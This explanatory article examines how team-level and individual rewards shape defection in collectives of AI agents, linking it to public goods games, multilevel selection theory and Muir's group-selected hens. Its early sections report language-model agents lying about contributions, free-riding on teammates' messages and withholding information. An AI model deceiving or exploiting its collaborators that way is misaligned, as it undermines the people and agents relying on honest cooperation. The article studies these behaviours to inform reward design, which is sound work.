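# When team-level rewards suppress defection inside collectives of AI agents

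## Why members of a group defect, and what a team-level reward changes

A collective of AI agents is a group of AI programs that work on a task together. They divide the work, send one another messages and combine what they find. Most such agents today are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can then write, reason and use software tools. Some collectives are very large. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at once in the group that made its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-standing question about the equations of fluid flow.

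Developers who train such a group can reward each agent for its own output, use a *team-level reward*, which members receive based on the whole group's result, or combine the two. The choice matters because under some scoring rules an agent does best by letting its teammates do the work or by misleading them.

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, trained small language models in groups of four under both rules. Each agent received one private number between 1 and 99, and the group succeeded if any member submitted all four numbers in ascending order. No agent could do this without hearing from the others. When any member's success earned the reward for everyone, the trained groups solved 93% of new problems. When each agent earned a reward only for its own correct list, they solved 13%. During training, more and more agents on individual rewards waited to read their teammates' numbers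 before sending their own, and many eventually stopped sending at all. This happened even though all four agents ran on the same learned weights. Each condition had only one training run, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is very wide.

Staying silent while reading everyone else's numbers is *free-riding*, or taking a share of what the group produces while contributing little to it. Free-riding is one form of *defection*, behaviour that benefits a member at the expense of its group. Deceiving fellow members is another. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) let groups of five language-model agents discuss how much they would pay into a common pool, then had each agent choose its payment privately. They counted a deception when the payment differed from the stated amount by more than 5 tokens or 25%. In groups of Qwen Plus,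 an Alibaba model, that could talk only in public, about a third of the messages containing a promise met that definition. An agent that promises 15 tokens and pays nothing keeps its tokens, and it gains more if the promise persuades others to pay. Competition for a fixed stock of rewards is another motive to deceive. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), one self-interested agent joins a team that has already learned to cooperate, and it is expected to learn to send its teammates false information when they compete for the same resources.

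### The public goods game

Economists study free-riding with a simple game. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, gave each of four players 20 tokens per round. Each player decides how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a joint project. The project turns every contributed token into k = 1.6 tokens, and the four players split the product equally, whoever paid for it. A contributed token therefore returns 1.6/4 = 0.4 tokens to each player, including the one who gave it. If player i contributes g_i tokens, that player's income is

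income_i = 20 − g_i + 0.4 × (total contributions of all four).

A player who contributes one token gets back 0.4, a net loss of 0.6. The group of four gets back 1.6 in total, a net gain of 0.6. The table below shows one player's income when some of the other three players contribute everything and the rest of them contribute nothing.

| Others who contribute all 20 tokens | Income from contributing 20 | Income from contributing 0 |
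|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

Withholding pays 12 tokens more in every row. Yet if all four members withhold, they end up with 20 each instead of the 32 they would get if all contributed. This is a *social dilemma*, in which each member does better by defecting but all do worse if all defect. The dilemma exists whenever k is between 1 and the number of players n. If k is below 1, the project loses tokens and nobody should contribute. If k is above n, a contributor gets back more than one token for each token given, so selfish players will contribute too.

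Real people only partly follow this arithmetic. In the final round of Fehr and Gächter's games without punishment, between 53% and 75% of players contributed nothing, and the others gave little.

The players in this game already split the project's product equally, but the dilemma remains because each player keeps the tokens they don't contribute. A full team-level reward pools those tokens too, so each of the four players receives a quarter of the group's total income. That total is 80 tokens plus 0.6 for each token contributed, so contributing one more token now earns a player an extra 0.15 instead of losing them 0.6. Pooling only part of each income can also be enough, and a formula gives the minimum share. For AI agents, this means that an equal bonus for group success may not remove the dilemma if each agent alone still bears the burden of its own effort.

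### How training produces defection

An agent can learn to defect without working through this arithmetic. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that scores the outcome. Training then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns what it observes into what it does, so that actions with better outcomes become more likely. *Multi-agent reinforcement learning* trains several agents at once. Du, Leibo and colleagues explain in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) that this is harder than training one agent, partly because each agent's surroundings change as the others learn.

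The method of Jha and colleagues is a concrete case. For each problem, eight separate teams make an attempt. The program subtracts the average team reward from each team's own reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the eight rewards vary:

A = (R − average R) / standard deviation of R.

Suppose two teams succeed and score 1 while six fail and score 0 (the real rewards also include a small penalty for length). The successful teams get an A of about +1.7 and the failed ones about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of everything the members of the successful teams wrote, including their messages, and lowers the probability of what the failed teams wrote. Teams that shared their numbers succeeded more often, so training made sharing more common.

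When agents are rewarded individually, each agent's reward depends on its own list, and telling others its number does not improve that list. The reward also falls as the agents write more, so sending the number slightly lowers the sender's reward.

Individual rewards did no visible harm in a second task, in which the agents searched a branching set of rooms for an exit. Jha and colleagues explain that any agent could reach the exit alone and that teammates' reports helped it do so. This explains why agents would read reports better than it explains why they would write them, since a report helps only its readers. The agents may have kept writing reports because they had first learned from demonstrations that included messages.

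### Paying the team and selecting the team

"Team-level" can refer to the rule described so far, which rewards every member based on the group's result. It can also refer to *between-group competition*, in which groups that do better gain more reward, survive more often or leave more copies than groups that do worse. For example, an animal breeder who keeps all the birds from the most productive cages is selecting groups without giving each bird a share of a reward.

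In the public goods game, a free-rider grouped with three full contributors earns 44 while they earn 24 each, for a group average of 29. A group of four contributors averages 32. If individuals leave copies in proportion to their income, free-riders become a larger share of every mixed group. If whole groups leave copies in proportion to their average income, the all-contributor group becomes more common. Biologists call it *multilevel selection* when both processes run at once, and either can prevail. Paying every member a quarter of the group's total income removes the free-rider's advantage within the group, so no competition between groups is necessary.

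Current training methods often mix the two ideas. In the scheme of Jha and colleagues, all members of a team receive the same reward, and the update also depends on how that team did against seven others. Zarov and colleagues train a chief executive agent and up to eight specialists in a similar way. They compare the agents' shared weights to a gene pool, in which training reinforces successful roles. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) describes a scheme closer to selection, in which a supervisor agent studies how a whole team of coding agents performed and designs the next one, though it redesigns the team rather than copying the best one as a breeder would.

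### Two causes of free-riding

The most familiar reason an agent free-rides is that contributing lowers its private payoff, which may include an individual score or a penalty for effort. Du and colleagues illustrate this with football. Players who care only about winning will pass to whoever has the best chance of scoring. If players get a bonus for each goal they score, one may shoot when a pass would have been better.

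Free-riding can also appear when nobody has a private payoff. If every member receives the same reward, the reward doesn't show who earned it. Working this out is the problem of *credit assignment*. If three agents do the work, a fourth does nothing and the team succeeds, training reinforces the idleness along with the work. Over many attempts, teams with an idle member should succeed less often, so on average the reward does favor effort. But this signal is weak, and it gets weaker as the team grows and each member's effort makes less difference to the result. The outcome can be a *lazy agent*, one that learns to contribute almost nothing because the shared reward arrives anyway. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found this even in a team of two.

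Credit assignment is harder in long tasks. Zhang (2026) points out that one critical message can turn a 1,500-step attempt from failure into success in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of how developers train teams of language models. If every message receives equal credit, the critical one gets no more weight than routine chatter. The developers of Kimi K2.5, a model that directs many copies of itself, avoided this problem by training only the agent in charge and freezing the rest.

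The two causes call for opposite remedies. If agents are protecting a private payoff, sharing more of the reward should help. If the training signal doesn't show who contributed, sharing more may make things worse, and scoring agents separately should help, though it risks giving them private payoffs again. Mao, Gong and Xiao (2020), in *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing*, encountered this trade-off with simulated routers that had to keep the busiest link in a network from overloading. They tried three networks, with ten training runs for each reward on each network. A shared reward based on the whole network measured exactly what they wanted, but it led to a stable solution in only 30%, 30% and 10% of runs. Rewarding each router for the state of its own links raised this to 50%, 40% and 30%, and adding the two rewards together raised it to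 60%, 50% and 50%. Mao and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and ten runs is not many.

Even when a member of a group gains nothing by defecting, training may not find the cooperative behaviour. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested language models in a game that gave them no private reason to withhold anything. Ten copies of a model needed pieces of information from one another to complete tasks. Sending a piece carried no penalty, the sender kept its own copy, and every agent was instructed to maximise the revenue of the whole system. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, completed only 17% of the tasks that perfect play would have achieved. It reached 95% when software answered all requests automatically, but only 15% when software made all the requests and o3 just had to answer them.

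Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withheld information. That seems right for o3 but is less convincing for o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game and did much worse when software made the requests automatically. The volume of automatic requests may have been part of o3-mini's problem. None of the models had trained on this game, so whatever made o3 withhold information must have come from its earlier training.

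### Four conditions

Researchers have varied four conditions that could change the answers to these questions. The first is the *retained share* s, the fraction of its own reward that an agent keeps while the other members divide the rest. In a group of n agents, s = 1/n is full team reward. Developers can also combine individual and team rewards, as in *Stronger-MAS* (2025), where one agent writes code and another tests it. Each earns a score for its own role plus a weighted team score, which is the share of tests that the finished program passes.

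In a larger group, more members split the return on each contribution, and training has to assign credit among more of them.

The *mixing regime* is the rule that assigns members to groups and moves them between groups. It may keep groups fixed, reshuffle them at random or put similar members together. Fehr and Gächter kept some groups of four together for ten rounds and redrew others every round.

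*Policing* means that group members remove the gain from defection by undoing the defection or punishing it. In Fehr and Gächter's version, players saw what each other player had contributed and could then spend their own tokens to cut another player's income by 10% per punishment point.

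## Models of selection between groups: how small and how separate groups must be

Biologists have long disagreed about whether competition between groups can outweigh the advantage of free-riding inside them. In the 1960s George Williams and John Maynard Smith persuaded many colleagues that it rarely could. According to the review *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026), competition between groups seemed to prevail only if groups were small, few individuals moved between them, and whole groups died out or multiplied. Later models quantified these conditions.

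### The Price equation

In the early 1970s the population geneticist George Price showed how to split the effect of selection into a part that acts between groups and a part that acts within them. Gardner and Grafen (2009), in *Capturing the superorganism*, write the equation in this form:

Δp = cov(w_i, p_i) + E[cov(w_ij, p_ij)]

The variable p_ij is 1 if member j of group i cooperates and 0 if it defects. The fraction of cooperators in group i is p_i, and Δp is the change over one generation in the fraction of cooperators in the whole population. A member's fitness, w_ij, is its expected number of offspring divided by the population average, and w_i is the average of w_ij over group i. The covariance of two quantities, written cov, is positive when they tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. E is the average over all groups.

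The between-group term, cov(w_i, p_i), is positive if groups with more cooperators leave more offspring. The within-group term is negative if cooperators leave fewer offspring than defectors in their own group. The equation assumes that groups are the same size and that offspring inherit the trait unchanged.

In a simple example, one group of ten has 8 cooperators and another has 2. Everyone starts with a fitness of 10 offspring. Each cooperator lowers its own fitness by 1 and adds 0.5 to the fitness of every member of its group, including itself.

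| | Group with 8 cooperators | Group with 2 cooperators | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring per cooperator | 13 | 10 | 12.4 |
| Offspring per defector | 14 | 11 | 11.6 |
| Total offspring | 132 | 108 | 240 |
| Cooperators before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Cooperators after | 78.8% | 18.5% | 51.7% |

The share of cooperators falls within each group but rises overall, because the group with most of the cooperators produces more offspring. In the Price equation, the between-group term of +0.030 and the within-group term of −0.013 add up to this rise of 1.7 percentage points.

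This gain depends on cooperators being unevenly spread across the starting groups. If the offspring mix and form new groups of ten at random, cooperators and defectors will on average have the same number of cooperators among their nine groupmates, so both get the same help from others. But each cooperator also gives up 1 and gets back only 0.5 from its own contribution. In a large population, the share of cooperators therefore falls from 51.7% to about 50.6% in the next generation and keeps falling after that.

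The Price equation gives the same answer. With these payoffs, cooperation spreads only if more than a fifth of the total variation in cooperation lies between groups. That share was 36% in the original pair of groups. In groups of ten formed at random, it is about 10%, due to chance alone.

Cooperation would also disappear if the two groups stayed separate forever, because defectors gain on cooperators within each group every generation. For cooperation to last, some process has to keep recreating the differences between groups.

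Cooperation can spread even in randomly formed groups if the groups are very small. Each cooperator in the example creates 5 extra offspring in total. If a group of four shared these equally, the cooperator's own share would be 1.25, which is more than the cost. A cooperator whose own share is less than the cost is a strong altruist. Biologists came to think that strong altruism could evolve only if altruists tended to group with other altruists. *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model* (2024) reports an exception in one of the two classic models of randomly formed groups, which differ in how members of the same group compete.

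### Group size and the number of groups

Selection between groups needs the groups to differ, and groups that split in two can recreate those differences. Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak analysed such a model in 2006, and Lehmann, Keller and colleagues rederived its main result by another method in *Group selection and kin selection* (2007). The model has m groups, and at each step one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its payoff. A cooperator gives up c of its own payoff to create a benefit b, which the other members of its group share. When a group reaches its maximum size n, it usually loses a random member. With a small probability q, it splits in two instead, and a randomly chosen group dies out.

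Selection favours cooperation in this model if

b/c > 1 + n/m.

Here, "favours" means that a single cooperator is more likely to eventually take over the whole population than a newcomer whose behaviour does not affect anyone's payoff.

The condition assumes weak selection, meaning that payoffs only slightly change an individual's chance of reproducing. It also assumes that groups split so rarely that each becomes all cooperators or all defectors before the next split. A lone cooperator's descendants must therefore take over their own group first, while selection within the group disfavors them. Their group then competes with groups of defectors, and selection favors it. Larger groups make the takeover harder, while more groups give competition between groups more chances to favor cooperators.

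The simple formula is an approximation for many large groups. Without migration, the exact version has m − 2 in place of m.

| Group size n | Number of groups m | b/c must exceed (simple formula) | b/c must exceed (exact version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 50 | 5 | 11 | 17.7 |

Cooperation needs to create only about 10% more than cooperators give up when there are a hundred groups of ten, but many times what they give up when there are five groups of fifty. Few tasks would offer such a large return.

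### Migration between groups

Migrants carry defection into cooperative groups. If each offspring moves to another group with probability μ, the condition becomes

b/c > 1 + n/m + μ/q.

For a hundred groups of ten, the threshold rises from 1.1 to 2.1 if migration is as common as splitting, and to 11.1 if it is ten times as common. Since splitting is rare in this model, migration must also be rare to keep the threshold low.

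Lehmann and colleagues also worked out a version in which all adults die at once and every group splits each generation. The last term is then 2nμ instead of μ/q, so group size appears twice in the condition. With a thousand groups and 2% migration, the benefit must exceed 1.4 times the cost in groups of ten and about 3 times the cost in groups of fifty.

Cooperators in these models help regardless of what others do. Cooperation may survive more mixing between groups if cooperators are more cautious. According to *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012), altruism can spread under realistic conditions if altruists stop helping when too few others take part.

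*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) applies group boundaries to a model of people who use AI. Each simulated person learns a skill by imitating the most skilled person in their group. Most learners fall short, but results vary enough that someone occasionally surpasses the person they imitated and gives the next generation a better example. People who use AI as a *substitute* let it produce most of the work, which raises their average result but reduces variation. People who use AI as a *complement* take suggestions from it but do the work themselves, which raises the average less and preserves more variation. Substitute users therefore do better at first, but their group has less variation to build on. In one comparison, groups adopting complement use overtook groups adopting substitute use after 18 generations.

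The simulated people also copy each other's way of using AI and are more likely to copy someone more skilled. When anyone could copy anyone, substitute use took over. Zhong and colleagues then divided 1,000 people into three groups. One began without AI, one with 10% complement users and one with 10% substitute users. In a run where 85% of encounters were within people's own group, complement use spread through all three groups.

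In a wider set of runs, complement use took over only when the confined share was above about 90%. At lower shares, it sometimes rose by chance before substitute use displaced it. The two sets of runs used different settings, so they don't contradict each other, but a single run is weak evidence that 85% is enough. The remaining encounters draw on everyone, including people's own group, so with three equal groups a confined share of 90% leaves only about 7% of encounters with outsiders. Zhong and colleagues assumed the effects of AI on skill and variety, and they acknowledge that the model lacks strong empirical support.

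### How strong the competition between groups must be

Groups can be separate and still compete too weakly. Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, studied this with a model of infinitely many, infinitely large groups. Defectors gain on cooperators inside every group, while groups with higher average payoffs replace others with copies of themselves. The strength of this replacement relative to selection inside groups is λ. Cooperation survives in the long run only if λ exceeds a threshold:

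λ* = θ × (a defector's advantage in a group of cooperators) / (payoff of an all-cooperator group − payoff of an all-defector group)

The number θ measures how scarce groups made up almost entirely of cooperators are at the start. It is 1 if every mix of cooperators and defectors is equally common, and higher if these groups are scarcer than that. Suppose a cooperator gives up 1 point so that a partner gains 3. A defector among cooperators scores 1 point more than they do, and an all-cooperator group scores 2 points more per member than an all-defector group. The threshold is then 0.5 if θ is 1, and 1 if θ is 2.

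Crossing the threshold λ* doesn't bring full cooperation. If λ is twice λ*, the population's average payoff ends up halfway from that of an all-defector group to that of an all-cooperator group. If λ is four times λ*, the average payoff ends up three quarters of the way.

Some groups do best with a mix of cooperators and defectors, for instance when extra helpers get in each other's way. Even unlimited competition between such groups does not produce the best mix. Suppose a group with a fraction x of cooperators earns 2x − 1.5x² per member. Earnings peak at 0.67 when two-thirds of members cooperate and fall to 0.5 when all do. As the strength of competition between groups, λ, grows without limit, the population settles at one-third cooperators, where groups also earn 0.5.

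The population's average payoff cannot stay above that of nearly all-cooperator groups. Every group drifts towards defection, so new mixed groups ultimately come from groups that had more cooperators. If the average payoff rose above that of the nearly all-cooperator groups, those groups would die out and could no longer replenish the mixed ones. Cooney and colleagues call this limit the *shadow of lower-level selection*. *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* (2021) finds it whenever group success peaks at an intermediate level of cooperation. *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* (2024) extends it to contests between pairs of groups, although its formulas for those contests are conjectures.

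Demanding too much cooperation can also leave the population worse off. In a version of the model where cooperators choose how much effort to make, each member of a group earns e(10 − e) if everyone in it makes effort e. This payoff is highest at an effort of 5, where each member earns 25. But if defectors make no effort and λ equals θ, cooperators who make an effort of 5 die out and the population earns nothing. Cooperators who make half that effort survive, and the population averages 12.5.

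Assortment, in which individuals tend to meet others of their own type, makes cooperation easier to sustain. When a cooperator gives up c to provide a partner with b, the threshold λ* is equivalent to requiring b/c > 1 + θ/λ, which is 2 if λ equals θ. If individuals also have a 25% chance of meeting a partner of their own type and otherwise meet someone at random, the required ratio falls to 1.6. With the same assortment but no competition between groups, it would be 4. However, letting members interact with only a few neighbours can help cooperation in a single group but hinder it when competition between groups is strong.

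These models let each group compete with all the others. *The cancellation effect at the group level* points out that earlier group-selection models generally shared this assumption. Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, dropped it and also made conditions harsher for cooperation. Their groups, of about 100 individuals each, sit on a ring, and a cooperative group helps its two neighbours to its own disadvantage, so groups as well as individuals gain by defecting.

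Cooperation could still survive if selection inside groups was not too strong and competition was local. It did best when the more successful of a dying group's neighbours took its place. It benefited less when the most successful group in the whole population was chosen to expand, because such a group usually sits among other cooperative groups and replaces one of them.

### Group selection and kin selection

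Traulsen and Nowak presented their result as group selection and questioned whether *kin selection* could explain it. Under kin selection, helping spreads if its benefit to others, multiplied by the helper's relatedness to them, exceeds the helper's own loss. Relatedness measures how much more alike two group members are than two members of the population picked at random.

In the example of the two groups of ten, cooperators make up on average 64% of a cooperator's groupmates and 36% of a defector's. Relatedness is the difference between these shares, which is 0.29 when calculated from the unrounded figures. Each cooperator gives its groupmates 4.5 offspring in total and loses a net 0.5 of its own. Multiplying 4.5 by 0.29 gives 1.3, which is 0.8 more than the loss. This matches the gap in the table between the average cooperator's 12.4 offspring and the average defector's 11.6. In random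 groups relatedness is zero, so nothing offsets the loss.

Lehmann and colleagues did the same for the Traulsen–Nowak model and recovered its exact condition. Splits and migrations in that model are so rare that all members of a group descend from a single ancestor by the time one happens, so relatedness is 1, the highest possible value, whenever groups compete. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that calling group selection a different mechanism only causes confusion.

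Many researchers accept the mathematics without accepting that conclusion. Martins and Nomura reviewed 94 studies, 68 of which discussed whether the two accounts are equivalent. Of these 68, 12 treated the accounts as equivalent without qualification, 3 treated them as not equivalent, 14 accepted that the mathematics matches but held that the explanations differ, and 39 gave mixed or case-dependent answers. One of the two reviewers made all the classifications, so the exact counts are less reliable than the overall pattern.

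Part of the disagreement is about causes. If naturally fast breeders happen to live in the same group, the between-group term of the Price equation is positive even though nobody affects anyone else's success. The equation alone can't show whether belonging to the group affected its members' success.

### When a group acts like a single optimiser

Competition between groups can spread cooperation without making each group work like a well-designed whole. Gardner and Grafen asked when biologists may treat a group as a single agent that tries to maximise its reproductive success. They tested six links between natural selection and optimisation, including that no rare new variant can spread if all groups already do as well as possible, and that some new variant can spread if all groups fall equally short.

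All six links hold if the members of each group are clones. Four hold if members differ genetically but something fully represses competition among them, so that everyone in a group has the same expected number of offspring. If members differ genetically and can compete, none of the six is guaranteed.

Repressing competition is less effective than cloning because an improvement may require different variants to come together in one group, and nothing ensures they will. A population can then get stuck with groups that could do better. Gardner and Grafen also argue that policing, which can repress competition, is a cause of group-level design and can't be explained as a product of that design.

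*A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) extends the result to insect colonies with one queen and workers that don't reproduce. All six links hold there, whether the queen's genes, the workers' genes or both determine how the colony behaves. Since only the queen reproduces, there is no selection inside the colony. When the workers influence the colony's behaviour, one of the links has force only if they are related to the queen.

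Sharing weights doesn't by itself remove competition inside a team, even though it makes copies of one language model look like clones. In *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, Mintz and Fu (2024) note that learning in a single agent is equivalent to selection among the strategies it can use, so actions can compete even when the agents are identical. In the number-sharing task of Jha and colleagues, for example, silence won out over sharing under individual rewards. A full team reward pays all members equally, much like Gardner and Grafen's repressed competition. If the agents have separate weights, it may also have the same weakness, because an improvement that needs two agents to change at once may never get started.

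## Hens selected by the cage

An animal breeder can create conditions for group selection that are rare in nature. The breeder decides how many animals share a cage, whether they are relatives and which cages supply the next generation, and no animal moves between cages. William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, says in ProSocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016) that this is why he tried group selection on laying hens. Colleagues laughed at the plan because they thought biologists had already discredited group selection.

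Hens in shared cages peck one another, sometimes to death. According to *The genetic architecture of socially-affected traits*, between 22% and 37% of crossbred hens with intact beaks died in one study, compared with 2% to 3% of beak-trimmed hens from the same crosses. Trimming hurts the birds and doesn't change their tendency to peck.

Ordinary breeding had trouble with this because nobody could tell which hen in a shared cage had laid which egg. Muir recalls that breeding companies therefore moved their test birds into single cages, where they could count each hen's eggs, but made little progress. A hen that lives alone has no other hens to peck, so she may have an excellent laying record even if she or her daughters would injure their neighbours in a group.

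### Muir's experiment

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reports a breeding programme that began in 1982 with White Leghorns, a common egg-laying breed. Muir housed each sire family, meaning hens with the same father, together in one cage, and kept or rejected the whole family according to how its hens did as a group. The hens had intact beaks. He also bred an unselected control line of about the same size, housed one hen to a cage.

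| Selected line, per year | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen placed in the cage | 91 | 237 |
| Total egg mass per hen | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

The weight of a single egg did not change. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, while the rate of laying kept rising by about 4% per generation.

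Eggs per hen rose by 160%, mostly because the hens lived longer. At the old laying rate, a hen that survived 348 days would have produced about 181 eggs, twice the original 91.

In generation 6, mortality among the unselected hens in single cages was 9.1%, almost the same as among the selected hens in groups. Muir infers that the selected hens had nearly stopped killing their cage-mates and that trimming their beaks would save few or no further lives. The fall in mortality from 68% is weaker evidence by itself, because it compares hens from different years, and deaths from pecking depend heavily on light, crowding and climate.

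Craig and Muir (1996), in a companion paper under the same title, avoided that problem by comparing three stocks side by side after seven generations of selection: the selected line, the unselected control it descended from, and a commercial strain. They housed each stock in 48 cages of twelve hens, all with intact beaks. The selected hens had the fewest aggressive encounters and the commercial hens had the most. In fearfulness, feeding and movement, the selected hens were mostly like the control hens, so selection had mainly changed how the hens treated one another.

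Craig and Muir also examined injuries. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) summarises their work, reporting that the selected hens had better plumage than both other stocks and did not differ significantly in body weight.

### Did breeding from the best individuals fail?

Popular accounts usually add a second part to this experiment. In the ProSocial World interview, the biologist David Sloan Wilson describes a parallel line in which Muir bred from the most productive hen in each cage. Wilson says that within a few generations the birds in this line were violent, and in one cage six of the nine hens were dead. ScienceBlog's *Evolution Is Not Just About Survival of the Fittest Individual* repeats the story. Purdue Alumnus' *Down with the Pecking Order* instead says that Muir filled one cage with star layers and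 another with average hens.

Muir's 1996 summary of the experiment describes only the group-selected line and the unselected control. Muir also remarked that nobody could tell which hen had laid which eggs, so it would have been hard to pick the best layer in each cage. The commercial hens did fight more than the others, but they differed in ancestry as well as breeding history, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of selecting individuals.

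Better evidence comes from other animals. As a graduate student, Muir selected flour beetles that could survive in a group on very little food. The beetles evolved to grow faster, pupate first and then eat the slower ones. Ellen and colleagues describe an experiment by the biologist Michael Wade in which individual selection for larger beetle populations made the next generation's population smaller.

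Muir later tested the idea directly in Japanese quail, which also fight and sometimes eat one another. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes two lines he bred for body weight at six weeks, with limited access to food. He chose parents for the first line by their estimated genetic effect on their own weight, and for the second he also counted their estimated effect on their cage-mates' weight. After 23 rounds of selection, the first line had gained no weight, and its deaths had risen by about 0.32 with each hatch. The second line had gained about 0.52 grams per hatch.

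### Indirect genetic effects

The quail experiment relied on a way of dividing an animal's genetic influence into two parts. The *direct effect*, D, is the influence of its genes on its own result. The *indirect genetic effect*, S, is the influence of its genes on the result of each cage-mate. In a group of n animals, the result of animal i is

result_i = D_i + (sum of S over its n − 1 cage-mates) + non-genetic influences.

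An animal's genes therefore affect the population's total by

T_i = D_i + (n − 1) × S_i.

Suppose a hen in a cage of nine has genes that add 20 days to her own life and take 4 days from each of her eight cage-mates. In total, the cage loses 12 days (32 − 20). A breeder who selects hens only by how long each one lives will still favour her.

Breeding from the best individuals does not always backfire. If cage-mates are unrelated, it lowers the average result when

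variance(D) + (n − 1) × covariance(D, S) < 0.

The covariance is negative when animals that do well themselves tend to harm others. *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) estimates a variance of 24.6 and a covariance of −1.2 for quail in groups of 16. The sum is 24.6 − (15 × 1.2) = 6.6, so harm to cage-mates cancels almost three quarters of the progress a breeder would otherwise expect. With 22 birds in a cage, the sum would be negative if each bird still harmed each neighbour as much. Ellen and colleagues think the effect on each neighbour probably shrinks as groups grow, in which case it would take more than 22 birds to make the sum negative.

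The sign of the covariance differs between populations, even within one species. Estimates for survival in crossbred hens were clearly negative, while those for purebred hens were close to zero and could have been positive or negative. Mink that bite more also get bitten more, so selecting mink with fewer bite marks should reduce biting.

Indirect effects also explain why Muir's hens improved so fast. Offspring normally inherit only part of their parents' advantage, but in the first generations of his experiment they gained more than their parents' full advantage. Some geneticists told him this was impossible. *Group selection and social evolution in domesticated animals* (Wade, Bijma and colleagues, 2010) calls the extra source of improvement "hidden heritability". A hen bred from a good cage inherits her parents' direct effects and also lives among hens that do her less harm. Estimates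 collected by Ellen and colleagues attribute at least a third of the heritable variation in hens' survival to effects on cage-mates.

### Scoring the group or housing relatives together

Muir scored whole cages and also filled each cage with sisters and half-sisters. Either change could have reduced the pecking. If an aggressive hen lives with her sisters, they tend to carry the same genes and peck her too, which lowers her own record. Her individual score then reflects some of the harm that aggression does, even if the breeder doesn't score whole cages.

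Ellen and colleagues calculated the expected effect of each change on its own, using genetic estimates from crossbred hens with intact beaks and a strong tendency to live longer at one another's expense. The table gives the predicted change in survival time, in days per generation, when the chosen parents score one standard deviation above average.

| Cage-mates | Each hen scored separately | Whole cage scored |
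|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | −8.1 | +10.5 |
| Half-sisters | 0.0 | +17.5 |
| Full sisters | +8.1 | +24.1 |

Scoring the cage as a whole turns a loss into a gain even when the hens are unrelated. Every hen in a cage then has the same chance to breed, so the within-group term of the Price equation is zero and a hen gains no breeding advantage by harming her neighbours. Housing full sisters together also turns the loss into a gain, even when each hen is scored separately. Combining the two changes works better than either alone.

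Relatedness helps group scoring for another reason, which resembles the credit-assignment problem in training. The score of a cage of nine unrelated hens combines the effects of nine different sets of genes, and a breeder who keeps the cage keeps the bad hens along with the good ones. When the hens are sisters, a good score is better evidence of each hen's genes.

For purebred hens, the same calculation gives a gain of 9.7 days from scoring unrelated hens individually and 9.6 days from scoring their cage as a group. These hens did not generally live longer by harming others, so group scoring had no such conflict to remove.

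Muir, Bijma and Schinckel used quail to test the effect of housing. They put 16 birds in each cage and fed them once a day. Cage-mates all had the same father in one line and different fathers in the other. In both lines, they used the same standard statistical method to select the heaviest birds at 43 days, counting any bird that died before weighing as zero. Over 18 rounds of selection, body weight rose by 1.30 grams per round in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed cages, an increase indistinguishable from zero. In the later rounds, fighting and cannibalism killed 6.6% of birds in the family cages and 8.5% in the mixed cages.

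This experiment does not fully separate the two causes, even though the breeders changed only the housing. The statistical method scores each bird using its relatives' records. In the family cages those relatives were also its cage-mates, so the method gave some weight to the group's result. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel estimate that weight at 0.23, on a scale from 0 (scoring only individuals) to 1 (scoring only the group). In the mixed cages it was 0.

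Their model shows how much the combination matters. If g is the weight on the group and r is relatedness, the two enter the predicted response mainly through

g + r + (n − 2) × g × r.

For half-siblings, r is 0.25. In the family cages the expression equals 0.23 + 0.25 + 0.81, so the product term is larger than the other two combined. The model predicts that with half-siblings, a weight of 0.2 achieves nearly as much as full group scoring. With unrelated birds, it predicts that the same weight still achieves most of what full group scoring would, but that getting close to all of it takes a weight of about 0.8.

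Experiments with randomly formed groups support the prediction that group scoring can work without relatedness. Wade selected whole groups of flour beetles for larger or smaller populations and succeeded in both directions. Muir, however, says that selecting random groups "does not work very well" but at least prevents things from getting worse.

Wade's beetles also show that group selection need not produce gentler animals. In the lines he selected for small populations, the beetles evolved to eat more of one another's eggs, which improved their groups' scores, whereas killing reduced the scores of Muir's cages.

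### Costs in commercial breeding

Keeping or rejecting whole families speeds up inbreeding, because the next generation descends from fewer families. Breeders can limit this by combining group results with rules about how many offspring each family may contribute.

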